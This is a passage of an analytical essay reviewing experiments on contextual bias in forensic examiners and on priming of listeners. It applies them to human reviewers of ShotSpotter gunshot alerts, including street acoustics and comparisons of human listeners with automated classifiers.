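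That experiment, Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), used milder stories and included a control condition. Six experts each received eight pairs of prints from their own past casework, four that they had judged to be matches and four that they had judged to be non-matches. Half of each four were difficult. Four of the eight pairs came without a story, and the other four came with an ordinary piece of case information that contradicted the old decision. For example, the expert might read that the suspect had confessed, or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The experts changed six of their 48 decisions:

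| Earlier decision | Story | Judgments | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Pointed to a non-match | 12 | 4 |
| Non-match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Non-match | Pointed to a match | 12 | 0 |

The experts changed 17% of their judgments with a story and 8% without one. Later papers tend to repeat only the higher figure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), for example, reports the 17% but not the 8%. The difference could easily be chance. If the stories had no effect and the six changes fell at random, four or more would land in the half with stories about one time in three. Also, one expert made three of the six changes.

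The direction of the changes matters for gunshot review. Experts changed four of the twelve judgments they made after being given a story that pointed away from the suspect, but none after a story that pointed towards the suspect, such as a confession. The only expert who changed a non-match to a match did so without being given a story. Dror and Charlton suggest that fingerprint examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one, which would make an identification easier to reverse. The experiment does not support the idea that a confession makes experts see matches, but it is much too small to rule that out.

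### A DNA mixture without the testimony

A DNA sample can be hard to interpret when it contains DNA from several people. The instrument produces a chart whose peaks represent genetic markers. In a weak or degraded sample, a small peak may be a real marker or only noise, and the examiner has to decide which.

In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used a DNA mixture from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had testified against another man in return for a lighter sentence, and the original examiners concluded that this man could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same material to 17 other examiners without telling them about the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original examiners.

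Different people judged the DNA with and without the testimony, so the difference in their findings is weaker evidence of the testimony's influence than it looks. The original examiners may have worked under different rules, or needed less evidence before including someone. There is also only one original finding. If we count it as one opinion, two of the 18 opinions included the man, and picking one of the 18 at random would give an inclusion about one time in nine. The researchers also didn't choose the case at random, since they knew how it had turned out.

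The testimony can't explain why the 17 examiners reached three different conclusions from the same data, because none of them had heard it. Interpretations of mixtures also varied in two larger exercises, with 69 and 108 laboratories. Curley and colleagues suggest that context may have made the original examiners more consistent than the 17, but also somewhat biased. We can't tell from this study whether context makes examiners more consistent, because the original examiners produced only one finding and measuring consistency requires several.

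### Looking for traces on a computer

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror (2021) studied a task more like searching stored audio for a missed shot. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, they gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file from a work computer and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. A control group heard only about the leak. The other groups also received information suggesting strong guilt (the suspect had confessed), weak guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute) or innocence. The researchers counted how many of 11 traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner found.

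The innocence group found the fewest traces, and the weak-guilt group found the most. The examiners who heard about the confession found about as many as the control group. No examiner found all 11 traces, and about a quarter found four or fewer, although none of them was complex.

If incriminating information makes examiners find more, the confession should have had the largest effect. Sunde and Dror suggest that the wage dispute had more influence because it was ambiguous. Examiners who have heard a confession may also see less need to keep searching. Both explanations came after the results, and each group had only about 13 people, so a repeat of the experiment might rank the groups differently.

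Suspicion also may not have made the examiners worse at their job. The traces were real, so those who found more of them had searched more thoroughly, and the clearest drop in performance was in the group that expected innocence. Similarly, an analyst who knows that someone was shot may listen harder and find a faint shot that others would miss. But street recordings also contain echoes and other bangs that can be mistaken for shots, and we can't tell from the number of genuine traces examiners find how often they would report one that isn't there.

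Sunde and Dror also measured agreement within each group, using a coefficient on which 0.80 or more counts as strong and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. The highest score was 0.51, in the confession group, followed by 0.44 in the innocence group. Examiners within each group had the same file and the same story, but their observations still differed widely.

### Experiments that found little or no effect

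In *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?* (2008), Hall and Player gave 70 fingerprint experts the same poor-quality mark. Some read that it came from a forgery case and others from a murder. Many in the murder group said the case information had affected their analysis, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ reliably.

The experts knew they were taking part in a study, which may have made them more careful. They also all examined the same mark, and a different one might have produced a different result. The main limitation is that although the murder story was more upsetting than the forgery story, neither contained any hint about whose finger left the mark.

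José Kerstholt and colleagues found no significant effect of the case story in their Dutch bullet study, and had found none on shoeprint examinations in 2007. They also looked at real firearms cases in which a second examiner had repeated the first one's work. The second examiner was more inclined to find that the suspect's gun had fired the bullets. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the first examiner knew more about the case. Curley and colleagues call the second examiner's answer the more biased one, but the true source of the bullets was unknown, so it could equally have been the more accurate one.

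Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, studied people checking somebody else's fingerprint conclusion. Context influenced novices more than experts, and the novices made 46 errors while the experts made four. Experience seems to have given some protection, although there are also good reasons to think it can make experts rely too much on what they expect.

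*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent of these experiments. Fingerprint examiners and students received a full account of a mock crime, an account without the task-irrelevant details, or no account. They then compared fingerprints and footwear impressions, some of which matched. Neither removing those details nor withholding the account had any effect. The examiners did better than the students on fingerprints but no better on footwear.

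This result counts against having laboratories withhold case information, because the experiment tested that remedy directly. But redaction can only help if the full account would have influenced someone. If the account of the mock crime was too bland to do that, the experiment provides little evidence of what redaction would do in a case where a detective is sure of the answer.

The small null studies also can't rule out a moderate effect. Suppose case information raises the rate of changed judgments from 8% to 17%, as Dror and Charlton's figures suggest. An experiment would need about 250 judgments with case information and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. Dror and Charlton had 24 of each, Hall and Player had 70 in total, and the bullet study had even fewer. With samples this small, studies of the same moderate effect could easily get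 opposite results.

### Doubtful evidence and pointed stories

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the studies, because they tend to find bias when the evidence is ambiguous. In a 2005 experiment by Dror's group, an emotional story made university students more likely to see a match, but only when the fingerprints were unclear. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six changed decisions involved difficult pairs. Stewart and Kukucka cite the same pattern in studies of bitemarks and polygraph charts.

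A detective's opinion is more likely to change a listener's label when the recording is poor. Suppose a listener starts from even odds and calls a sound gunfire only when the odds are at least ten to one. A poor recording with a likelihood ratio of three in favour of gunfire leaves the odds at three to one, so the listener doesn't call it gunfire. If the listener also multiplies the odds by five because a detective thinks it was gunfire, they rise to fifteen to one and the listener calls it gunfire. With a clear recording, which has a likelihood ratio of a thousand for or against gunfire, the detective's opinion doesn't change the label.

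Ambiguity alone doesn't explain these results, however. Hall and Player used a poor-quality mark and found no effect on conclusions, and Kerstholt's bullet pairs were evidently hard enough for examiners to change their minds about them. It also seems to matter whether the story implies an answer, as the Madrid story did, or only raises the stakes, as the murder story did. An analyst who hears "this was a homicide" is in roughly the position of Hall and Player's experts, while one who hears "the shot came from his car" is closer to that of the Madrid group, although the source is less authoritative.

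The results may also differ because Dror's fingerprint experts did not know they were in an experiment on bias, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Dror co-authored all four of the experiments above that reported effects on examiners, while other teams produced the null results. This doesn't make either set of findings wrong, but it would be useful for researchers outside Dror's group to repeat the experiments with more examiners.

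### How strong the evidence is as a whole

In *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019), Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko systematically reviewed 29 studies from 14 disciplines. Eleven of the studies were about fingerprints, and the other disciplines had one to three each. Among studies of practitioners or trainees, nine of the 11 that tested the effect of information about a suspect or crime found one. So did all four that tested the effect of knowing an earlier decision, and all four that tested the effect of how examiners received samples for comparison.

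This evidence is stronger than the individual experiments above might suggest, and it extends well beyond fingerprints. But Cooper and Meterko go further than their own count supports when they say that "29 studies in 14 disciplines" demonstrate confirmation bias. Two of the 11 studies that tested case information found it had no effect, and Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence.

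A count of positive results also doesn't measure how large the effect is. A study in which context changed one judgment in 50 would count the same as one in which it changed half of them. The count will also overstate the evidence for an effect if journals are less willing to publish null results. A meta-analysis would help with the first problem by pooling effect sizes, but there doesn't seem to be one for forensic examiners. It would be difficult to produce because one experiment measured changed fingerprint decisions and another measured the number of emails found on a computer.

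Cooper and Meterko work for the Innocence Project, which tries to free people who have been wrongly convicted. In a guest post for CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, the organisation's researchers recommend limiting examiners' access to information they don't need, such as whether a suspect confessed. The Innocence Project has an obvious interest in the subject, as do the examiners who dismiss the research, but the review openly describes the flaws in the studies it counts.

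Curley and colleagues cite several of those flaws in their case against the literature. Samples are often tiny, and some researchers ran statistical tests on samples too small for them. None of the researchers explained how they randomised participants. Some participants knew more than others about what the researchers were looking for, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. These flaws seriously weaken any estimate of how common contextual bias is, but they do less damage to the claim that it can happen. The Madrid experiment is fairly good evidence that it can, despite having only five participants.

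The use of students is another objection, and Pena's results show why it matters. Students were worse than examiners at comparing fingerprints, so a print that is ambiguous to a student may be clear to an expert. An experiment with students could therefore find bias in cases where experts would show none. (Even critics can lose track of who took part. Curley and colleagues at one point describe the students in the 2005 experiment as fingerprint examiners.)

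They also doubt that the experiments resemble real work, in which examiners use their normal tools and procedures. This objection applies to most of the research, but not to Dror's two experiments, in which fingerprint experts worked in their usual way. Some of the stories examiners are told are also plausible. According to *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination include the suspect's criminal record.

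### Whether biased judgments are less accurate

Bias reduced accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Curley and colleagues describe an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva in which people were more likely to declare a fingerprint match when the case was serious, but were no less accurate overall. In another experiment by the same team, participants learned to associate a type of case with a particular answer, and their accuracy fell when a familiar story came with different evidence.

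Overall accuracy can hide changes in the kinds of errors an examiner makes. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners to their individual decision thresholds, and context could shift those thresholds. Suppose that listeners score sounds by how much they resemble gunfire. Gunshots score 2 on average and other bangs score 0, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A listener who calls everything above 1 gunfire will recognise 84% of the gunshots and mislabel 16% of the other bangs. If a call from a detective lowers the threshold to 0.5, the listener will recognise 93% of the gunshots but mislabel 31% of the other bangs.

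If nine in ten of the sounds police ask about are gunshots, the lower threshold raises the listener's overall accuracy from 84% to 91%, because most of the sounds are gunshots. It also nearly doubles the chance that the listener will call a firework a gunshot. The claims that context improves accuracy and that it endangers innocent people can therefore both be true of the same listener.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a more elaborate model that Bill Thompson uses to make a similar point. In this model, task-irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. That risk matters more in a court report than in a patrol alert, because mislabelling a harmless sound as a gunshot could lead a court to believe that someone fired a gun when they did not.

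Two experiments from 2025 have larger samples but tested members of the public, not examiners. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched short videos resembling security camera footage and then decided whether a face belonged to the person they had seen. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the face matched and a statement had told them so. Being good at recognising faces did not reduce the influence of the statements. Context helped when it was true, as one would expect, but in real cases the person judging the evidence doesn't know whether it is true.

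In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 148 people compared a picture of a robber with three other faces. The researchers randomly described one of the three as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often picked the supposed repeat offender, but the descriptions' overall effect on how similar the faces looked fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Many participants may not have been paying close attention, since only 21 of the 149 in the full study made fewer than two mistakes on six statements about what they had seen.

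The newer work has therefore not settled how large the effect is in trained examiners. There is still good evidence that case information can change an expert's conclusion, particularly when the material is ambiguous and the information points to an answer. The evidence that ordinary case information often does this is much weaker than the confident summaries suggest.

### What examiners think of their own judgment

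Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive bias and blindness* (2017). The examiners saw bias more readily in others than in themselves. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, and 52% agreed that it was a concern in their own field, but only 26% thought that it affected their own judgments. At least a quarter of the respondents must therefore have believed that bias was a concern in their field but did not affect their own judgments.

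Some of them may have been right. A survey can't show who is biased, and an examiner who works only on clear evidence, or never hears about the case, has little reason to worry. But many examiners in the survey also thought they could overcome bias by willpower, and the Madrid experiment is evidence against this. The researchers told those experts to ignore the story, and four of the five still changed their decisions.

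Hall and Player's results suggest that experts can also overestimate how much context influences them. Many of the experts in their study said the murder had affected them, but it had no detectable effect on their conclusions. A court should probably not give much weight to what gunshot analysts say about whether a detective's account influenced them.

### From prints to sounds

None of these experiments used gunshots, and applying their percentages to ShotSpotter would be a mistake. How often police information changes a label must depend on how many recordings are doubtful and how strongly the information suggests an answer. We can't learn either from the share of fingerprint decisions that changed in 2006.

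Ambiguity should still matter in gunshot review, because an outside opinion can tip a close decision whether the evidence is a print or a sound. A reviewer with a two-second clip full of echoes has much the same problem as an examiner with a smudged print. Gunshot reviewers will probably also contradict themselves or each other, since fingerprint and bullet examiners contradicted their own earlier judgments, and DNA and digital forensics examiners contradicted each other.

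The tasks in these experiments match gunshot review less well. Gunshot reviewers classify sounds, so their work is closer to a study mentioned in the CSAFE post than to the fingerprint experiments. That study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton could affect how anthropologists judged its sex. The closest parallels to counting shots are identifying small peaks in a DNA mixture and finding traces on the computer in Sunde and Dror's study, since in each case the examiner has to decide what is there before interpreting it. Relocation has no good parallel, because none of these experiments tested anything like an analyst's choice of sensors and pulses.

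The fingerprint experiments also apply more to forensic review than to real-time review, because their participants had unlimited time and an account of the case. Real-time reviewers are trained only briefly, so they could be as easy to influence as Langenburg's novices, but usually nobody has yet given them a version of events.

There is less evidence about the change that would most concern a defendant, where an analyst hears a shot after police say that someone fired a gun. The Madrid experts changed their judgments away from a match, and in Dror and Charlton's experiment none of the 12 judgments made with an incriminating story changed towards one. The DNA and digital studies provide some evidence that context can make judgments more incriminating, but the DNA study used a single case and the digital study used small groups.

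Context may also bias judgments of sounds more or less than it biases judgments of fingerprints. An examiner can go over a print ridge by ridge, while a bang lasts only a fraction of a second, though the listener can replay it and look at the waveform. Only experiments with recordings can show how much this difference matters.

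## Does expectation change what listeners hear in a recording?

Phoneticians have tested whether a suggestion can change what people hear in poor recordings of speech. How far their results apply to gunfire depends partly on how ambiguous recorded gunshots are, and a shot recorded by a microphone on a light pole several streets away can be very hard to identify.

### What a street does to a gunshot

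Close to the gun, the sound is short and simple. Hot gas bursts out of the barrel behind the bullet and makes a bang called the muzzle blast. For *Deciphering Gunshot Recordings*, Maher and Shaw fired a rifle about 12 metres from a pair of microphones on an open range. The muzzle blast lasted less than five milliseconds, and the whole sound, including echoes from the ground, lasted about ten. The clip a New York reviewer hears is about 200 times as long.

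Most of the rest of that clip is the street. Every wall sends back a delayed, weaker copy of the bang, and the microphone records all the copies added together. If s(t) is the sound the gun makes, and copies arrive after delays t₁, t₂ and so on with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the recording is roughly

a₁s(t − t₁) + a₂s(t − t₂) + a₃s(t − t₃) + …

The gun determines s, and the surroundings determine nearly everything else. When s lasts a few milliseconds and the copies keep arriving for a second or more, the overall shape of the trace depends mainly on the buildings. Maher and Shaw likewise warn that recordings full of echoes usually reveal more about the place than about the firearm. (The boom of a gunshot in a film is mostly echo.)

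ShotSpotter's reviewers look for a "sideways Christmas tree", a trace that starts wide and tapers off. Any sharp bang should leave that shape on a street where echoes die away, so a firecracker set off in the same spot as a gunshot should leave much the same trace. The shape could help a reviewer rule out a helicopter, but it is much less useful for ruling out a firecracker.

A gun and a firecracker may still differ in loudness or in their mix of frequencies, but loudness is a poor clue at a distance. Calhoun and colleagues published traces of three pistol shots from sensors 79 to 775 metres away, and distance alone did not predict signal strength. Most of the sound energy also goes where the barrel points (Maher and Routh, 2015, *Forensic Gunshot Acoustics*), so a pistol pointing away from a sensor might sound like something smaller or further off.

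The angle also changes the form of the sound. A high-speed photograph published by the Acoustical Society of America shows gas escaping from a revolver's cylinder as well as its muzzle. Microphones pick up the sound of the cylinder gas only when they are more than about 60 degrees off the line of fire. Newswise's *Physicists Shoot ‘Gunshot Forensics’ Forward Into Science* quotes Beck, one of the researchers, warning that analysts who don't understand such variations can reach the wrong conclusions.

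At nearby sensors, the sound can instead be too loud to record accurately. A recorder flattens anything above its maximum level, which engineers call clipping. The sensors in Calhoun and colleagues' traces reach their maximum at about 93 decibels, while a muzzle blast can exceed 150 near the gun. If the level were 150 decibels at one metre and fell by six with each doubling of distance, it would still be 110 at 100 metres. Buildings would often lower that, but clipping is clearly possible well down the street. Clipping hides how loud the bang was and distorts the shape of its waveform. Maher and Shaw note that the timing often survives, so the gaps between pulses are usually more reliable evidence than the pulses' shapes.

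### One shot or several

To count the shots in a recording, an analyst first has to decide which pulses are shots, because a single shot can produce several. If the bullet travels faster than sound, it creates a shock wave, which a microphone ahead of the gun picks up as a crack before the muzzle blast. The ground reflects both sounds. In a rifle recording in *Acoustical modeling of gunshots* (Maher, 2011), an echo of the crack arrives at 14 milliseconds, the muzzle blast at 21 and the echo of the muzzle blast at 23.

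Those pulses are too close together for anyone to count them as separate shots. But the gap between crack and bang grows with distance, because the bullet outruns the sound. Maher and Shaw also placed microphones beside a target 91 metres from the rifle. The bang took about 0.28 seconds to reach the target, and the bullet about 0.11. Allowing for the time the shock wave took to reach the microphones, the crack came roughly 0.15 seconds before the bang. According to Calhoun and colleagues, semi-automatic weapons can fire as often as every 0.2 seconds, and automatic weapons fire every 0.06 to 0.13 seconds. A listener could therefore mistake one rifle shot for two quick ones. A pistol bullet slower than sound can't cause this mistake, because it makes no crack.

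Echoes from buildings are a problem with any gun because they can keep arriving for several seconds. To find the start of each pulse, ShotSpotter's software compares the sound level just before and just after each moment, averaging over 50 milliseconds. A longer average would cause fewer false detections from echoes but miss shots fired close together, so no setting avoids both errors.

Shots fired at different times can still merge in a recording. Suppose two people stand 20 metres apart and the second fires 0.03 seconds after the first. A sensor 10 metres closer to the second gun receives both bangs at almost the same moment, so its recording may look like one shot. A sensor 20 metres closer to the first gun receives them 0.09 seconds apart.

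Comparing sensors can often show whether a second pulse is another shot or an echo. If someone fires twice from one spot, the gap between the two pulses is the same at every sensor, whereas an echo's delay varies. In Calhoun and colleagues' example, three of the five sensors recorded strong echoes, but only the first pulse of each shot fitted a straight path to all five. An analyst with five good recordings therefore has little discretion over the count. Expectations can influence the count more when there are only one or two recordings, or when several people are shooting.

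Expectations could also influence whether an analyst decides that one gun fired or two. *Shot-to-Shot Variation in Gunshot Acoustics Experiments* compared ten shots from each of several handguns and rifles and found differences between shots from the same gun, apparently because of small differences in the ammunition. A slight difference in sound between two shots is therefore weak evidence of a second gun, but an analyst who has been told there were two gunmen may give it more weight.

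### Words that nobody heard until someone suggested them

In 1994 David Bain, a young New Zealander, called emergency services to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A court convicted him of the murders, but he won a retrial after a long series of appeals. While preparing the recording of the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing that nobody had remarked on before. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, but disagreed about what Bain had said, if anything. The court kept the four seconds from the jury, which acquitted him in 2009.

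Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) used the recording in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* to find out what might have happened if the jury had heard it. They played it to 190 people and revealed evidence about the case in stages. Partway through, they split the listeners at random into two groups and primed only one group, by suggesting the incriminating phrase to it.

Almost nobody heard the phrase before it was suggested. In a summary of the results, Fraser (2011) reported that about 30% of the primed group heard it afterwards, and that about half of those still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had rejected it. That is about 15% of the primed group, compared with 14% of the other group, who had only met the phrase in a statement that the experts had rejected it. Getting the suggestion early therefore seems to have made little lasting difference compared with simply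 coming across the phrase, even alongside a correction.

People who heard the phrase were also more likely to find Bain guilty. The phrase may have persuaded them, or suspicion may have made them more likely to hear it. Listeners who distrusted the caller before they knew about any murder also tended to find him guilty.

A second experiment tested how easily listeners change their minds. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played a 15-second extract to 50 students, most of them on a forensic linguistics course. The students first listened with no suggestion. They listened again after reading that some people thought they heard "I shot the prick", and again after reading the same about "I can't breathe". Half got the two phrases in the opposite order. They could all replay the audio as often as they liked.

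None of the 50 listeners heard "I shot the prick" at first. About a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words, a number that fell to seven after the researchers first suggested a phrase. When the researchers suggested "I shot the prick", about half of each group accepted it. In the group that got it first, nearly all of those who accepted it said they were confident, and then all but one of them changed their minds when they read the other phrase.

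Most of the 19 students went from hearing nothing to hearing something after one mild sentence. This result is the most relevant to gunshots, because an analyst who searches stored audio for a missed shot may be listening to a stretch with no shot in it.

The two experiments differ on how long a suggestion lasts. In the first, about half of the people who had heard the suggested phrase still heard it after being told it was wrong. In the second, suggesting a different phrase almost completely stopped people from hearing the original one. An analyst who has heard a detective's theory might therefore benefit more from a specific alternative, such as a firework followed by its echo, than from a warning to keep an open mind. But the second phrase was also a suggestion and may have been wrong.

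In a 2020 experiment for an honours thesis, described in *Research Report*, Conor Clements played listeners a recording that probably contains no speech. It came from a true crime documentary whose makers said they had enhanced the audio and uncovered four incriminating phrases. On first listening, only ten people (6.6%) had any idea what the words might be, and no two wrote down the same thing. After phrases were suggested to them, 67%, 70% and 58% of listeners reported hearing three of the documentary's phrases, respectively. Some later identified the supposed speakers as men, women or children.

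Clements then told half the listeners that they would hear an enhanced version, though the audio was the same, and asked the others just to listen again. Both groups became more likely to accept the suggested phrases, and the increase was larger among those who were only asked to listen again. This matters for forensic review, where the company presents an analyst's eight hours of work as a strength. The extra time probably helps an analyst who starts without a theory, but it may make one who starts with a mistaken theory more confident in it. Clements did not test repeated listening without any suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether repeated listening affects these analysts differently.

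Listeners with some training in linguistics were just as easy to prime, and were more confident on average. But few of them would have had practice transcribing bad recordings, so this is weak evidence about specialists.

Priming also works better with some phrases than with others. Clements made up four other phrases, which worked less well than the documentary's. Clements suspects that they matched the documentary's phrases in their individual sounds but not in rhythm and melody. Invented phrases can still work, though. In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) took a covert recording from a murder trial, suggested words that only vaguely fitted the sound, and found that a very high proportion of listeners heard them.

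These listeners had less reason to expect an incriminating phrase than a detective would. Fraser and Kinoshita's students knew nothing about the murders. The earlier group knew about them and may have held on to the phrase more firmly, but the methods differed too much for a proper comparison. *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (2014) reports two experiments on another murder recording, one with a background story and one without. Fraser and Kinoshita cite it as evidence that suggested words are especially powerful in a trial.

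It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people heard or only what they were willing to say they heard. Fraser and Kinoshita asked whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, and a cautious person could answer yes without hearing it. The confidence ratings suggest that many did hear it. The difference may not matter much to a court, since a report that counts an imaginary shot is wrong either way. It matters more for prevention, because a stricter standard for reporting a shot might help an analyst who is too willing to say yes, but it wouldn't help one who hears the imaginary shot.

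### How well people recognise gunfire

Knowing how often gunshot reviewers make mistakes without a suggestion would help in estimating how far one could mislead them. However, published figures for how accurately people tell gunshots from fireworks, whether trained or not, are hard to find. WBEZ's *Gunshot Or Firework?* (2017), a news feature from the Chicago radio station, let its audience compare real recordings through headphones and reported that even experts struggle, but it was not a test. The ShotSpotter employee Paul Greene said in the 2013 hearing reported by the Associated Press that "classification is the hardest element of the process", because the company cannot control the surroundings in which people fire.

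The research on soldiers is about a different skill, locating gunfire by ear. Bevis (2016), in *Auditory Fitness for Duty*, studied how well people can do this with small-arms fire. Infantry personnel regard the skill as critical to their missions, but Bevis noted that little was known about the cues in a gunshot that make it possible.

More is known about how well machines can identify a gun from its sound. Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, recorded 45 firearms of 18 calibres and trained a neural network that identified the calibre correctly 98% of the time. A clean recording therefore contains much information about the gun. But they recorded in open, field-like places to avoid the echoes of a city. Their training and test clips also came from the same four recording sessions, which probably made the task easier. Maher and Shaw wrote in 2008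 that nobody had shown ordinary recordings, such as emergency calls, to be reliable for identifying particular firearms. The new result doesn't show that a person could identify a gun by listening to a street recording.

No published experiment appears to have measured how giving gunshot reviewers a police theory along with a recording affects the label, location or number of shots they assign. The closest non-speech evidence comes from everyday sounds. In *Were those coconuts or horse hoofs?*, Bonebright paired scenes of actions with the real sound, a similar sound or a very different one. People often misidentified the similar sounds but did better with the very different ones. If gunshots work the same way, a detective's account should be able to make a reviewer hear a firecracker, but not a car horn, as a gunshot.

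Expectation can also make an odd sound easier to notice. In *Informational factors in identifying environmental sounds in natural auditory scenes*, listeners identified sounds more accurately when the sounds didn't fit the background scene. A reviewer who expects fireworks on the Fourth of July won't necessarily miss a gunshot if it sounds different enough to stand out, but in doubtful recordings it doesn't.

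### People compared with a voice-recognition system

The Associated Press story about ShotSpotter's reviewers cited a study in which every listener did worse than an automatic system. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) asked whether a judge who compares two voices by ear would be more accurate than such a system. They used 61 pairs of roughly 15-second recordings. One recording in each pair resembled a noisy telephone call, and the other resembled an interview in an echoing room. The speaker was the same in 31 pairs.

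The 169 listeners came from Australia, North America and Spanish-speaking countries. For each pair they estimated a likelihood ratio for one speaker against two. The researchers scored each answer with a penalty. For a likelihood ratio LR in favour of one speaker, the penalty was

log₂(1 + 1/LR) if there was one speaker, and log₂(1 + LR) if there were two.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 1, which gives no information, scores an average of 1. The system scored 0.42 and the best listener scored 0.51. About 60% of the listeners scored 1 or more.

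Most of them weren't necessarily guessing, because the penalty for a confident mistake is severe. A listener who always answered 100 to one and was right 80% of the time would score about 1.34, worse than someone who never committed to an answer. But the system also did better on a simpler measure. It judged 87% of the pairs correctly, more than any listener did.

Another 57 people could both listen and see the system's answer. They did better than people who only listened, but none beat the system's score of 0.42, and those who stayed near its answers came closest. One person got slightly more pairs right than the system, at 89%. Basu and colleagues concluded that judges should rely on the validated system and not add their own listening.

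When the Associated Press asked one of the researchers, Geoffrey Morrison, whether ShotSpotter's algorithm would also do better without its reviewers, he said "I don't know" and added that the company should carry out validation to find out. The story includes no further explanation, but his own study gives several reasons for caution. The laboratory that helped run the study had developed the voice system, calibrated it for the same kind of recordings, and knew how often it was wrong. Nobody outside SoundThinking has comparable results for its classifier.

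The listeners were also untrained. A reviewer of the study objected to this and said that nobody had calibrated their answers. Basu and colleagues replied that judges have no training in this either. That is a good answer for judges, but gunshot reviewers have at least some training. Basu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained forensic practitioners matched or beat the automatic systems of the time.

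Machines can also misclassify sounds that were absent from their training data. Florida Atlantic University's *Gunfire or Plastic Bag Popping?* describes a classifier that labelled 75% of popping plastic bags as gunshots, but did well after the researchers added such sounds to its training data. Human reviewers are supposed to help catch such mistakes, and a person who knows what a plastic bag sounds like might catch this one.

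Listeners in the original study had leaned towards hearing two different speakers, and the researchers suspected that the poor recordings were the cause. In a follow-up, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) warned one group about the recording conditions in advance and gave another group clean versions of the same speech. Both groups still leaned towards hearing two speakers. Nobody had told these listeners anything about a case, so people can have a consistent bias even without that information, and a warning may not remove it.

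### Bangs, words and waveforms

A police theory about a bang is probably less suggestive than a transcript in one respect, because it doesn't introduce a new idea. Gunshot reviewers consider gunfire every time, whereas listeners to the Bain call had no reason to think of "I shot the prick" until someone suggested it. The theory could still make a reviewer accept weaker evidence. Listeners also have to supply less from their own knowledge to interpret a bang than to understand speech. Fraser and Kinoshita explain that indistinct speech doesn't contain enough acoustic information to identify the words, so listeners unconsciously fill in the rest from what they expect.

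The number and pattern of shots may be more open to suggestion than the label. If Clements is right that rhythm made the documentary's phrases persuasive, a description such as "three quick shots, a pause, then two more" could work in a similar way. An analyst who has read it knows when to listen for each pulse, and on a street with many echoes there may well be a faint noise at about the right moment. ShotSpotter's reviewers also listen for the rhythm, or cadence, of gunfire.

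Unlike most of the listeners in these experiments, gunshot reviewers can see the waveform, which should help when they use it to measure something. For example, an analyst who suspects that the fourth pulse is an echo can check whether it arrives after the same delay at other sensors, and the detective's opinion doesn't affect the result. In the Bain case, measurement was more useful for ruling out a suggestion than for identifying the sound. The phonetics experts had instruments and agreed that the officer's phrase was wrong, but they couldn't agree on a replacement.

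But a reviewer with less than a minute has little time to measure a waveform rather than judge it by eye. The description "a sideways Christmas tree" gives no width or rate of decay, so a reviewer who already believes a sound was gunfire can see that shape in many waveforms. Enlarging a waveform can make a faint echo look like a separate pulse, and an analyst who has found fewer shots than expected has a reason to enlarge it. Seeing the waveform may also make a reviewer more confident without providing new evidence, because it shows the same echoes the reviewer heard.

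An experiment could measure these effects without real cases. Calhoun and colleagues published the audio from their live-fire tests in Pittsburgh, which has real city echoes and a known number and position of shots. Researchers could add recordings of fireworks and other bangs from similar streets, then have some trained reviewers judge each clip with a true police account, some with a false one and some with none. If a false account changed only the labels of doubtful clips, the result would match the pattern in fingerprint research. If reviewers also counted shots that nobody had fired, that would be the closest equivalent yet to hearing words in Bain's breathing.

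## Does human review correct the algorithm?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like that, or even a simpler one that compares reviewers' labels with known sounds. The evidence on whether reviewers improve on ShotSpotter's algorithm comes mostly from figures that the company and its customers collected for other reasons. Real-time reviewers also know something about how the software classified the sound, which could influence them even without a police theory to follow.

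### The case for a listener

False positives led the company to add its own reviewers in 2011. Max recounts that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, gave up ShotSpotter that year because it kept sending deputies after firecrackers and backfiring cars. Helicopters and trucks downshifting on a nearby interstate also set off the sensors. He quotes a 2019 paper by Renda and Zhang, which reports that in noisy places gunshot detection systems missed up to 9% of gunfire and mistook about 25% of similar sounds, such as popping balloons and clapping hands, for gunfire.

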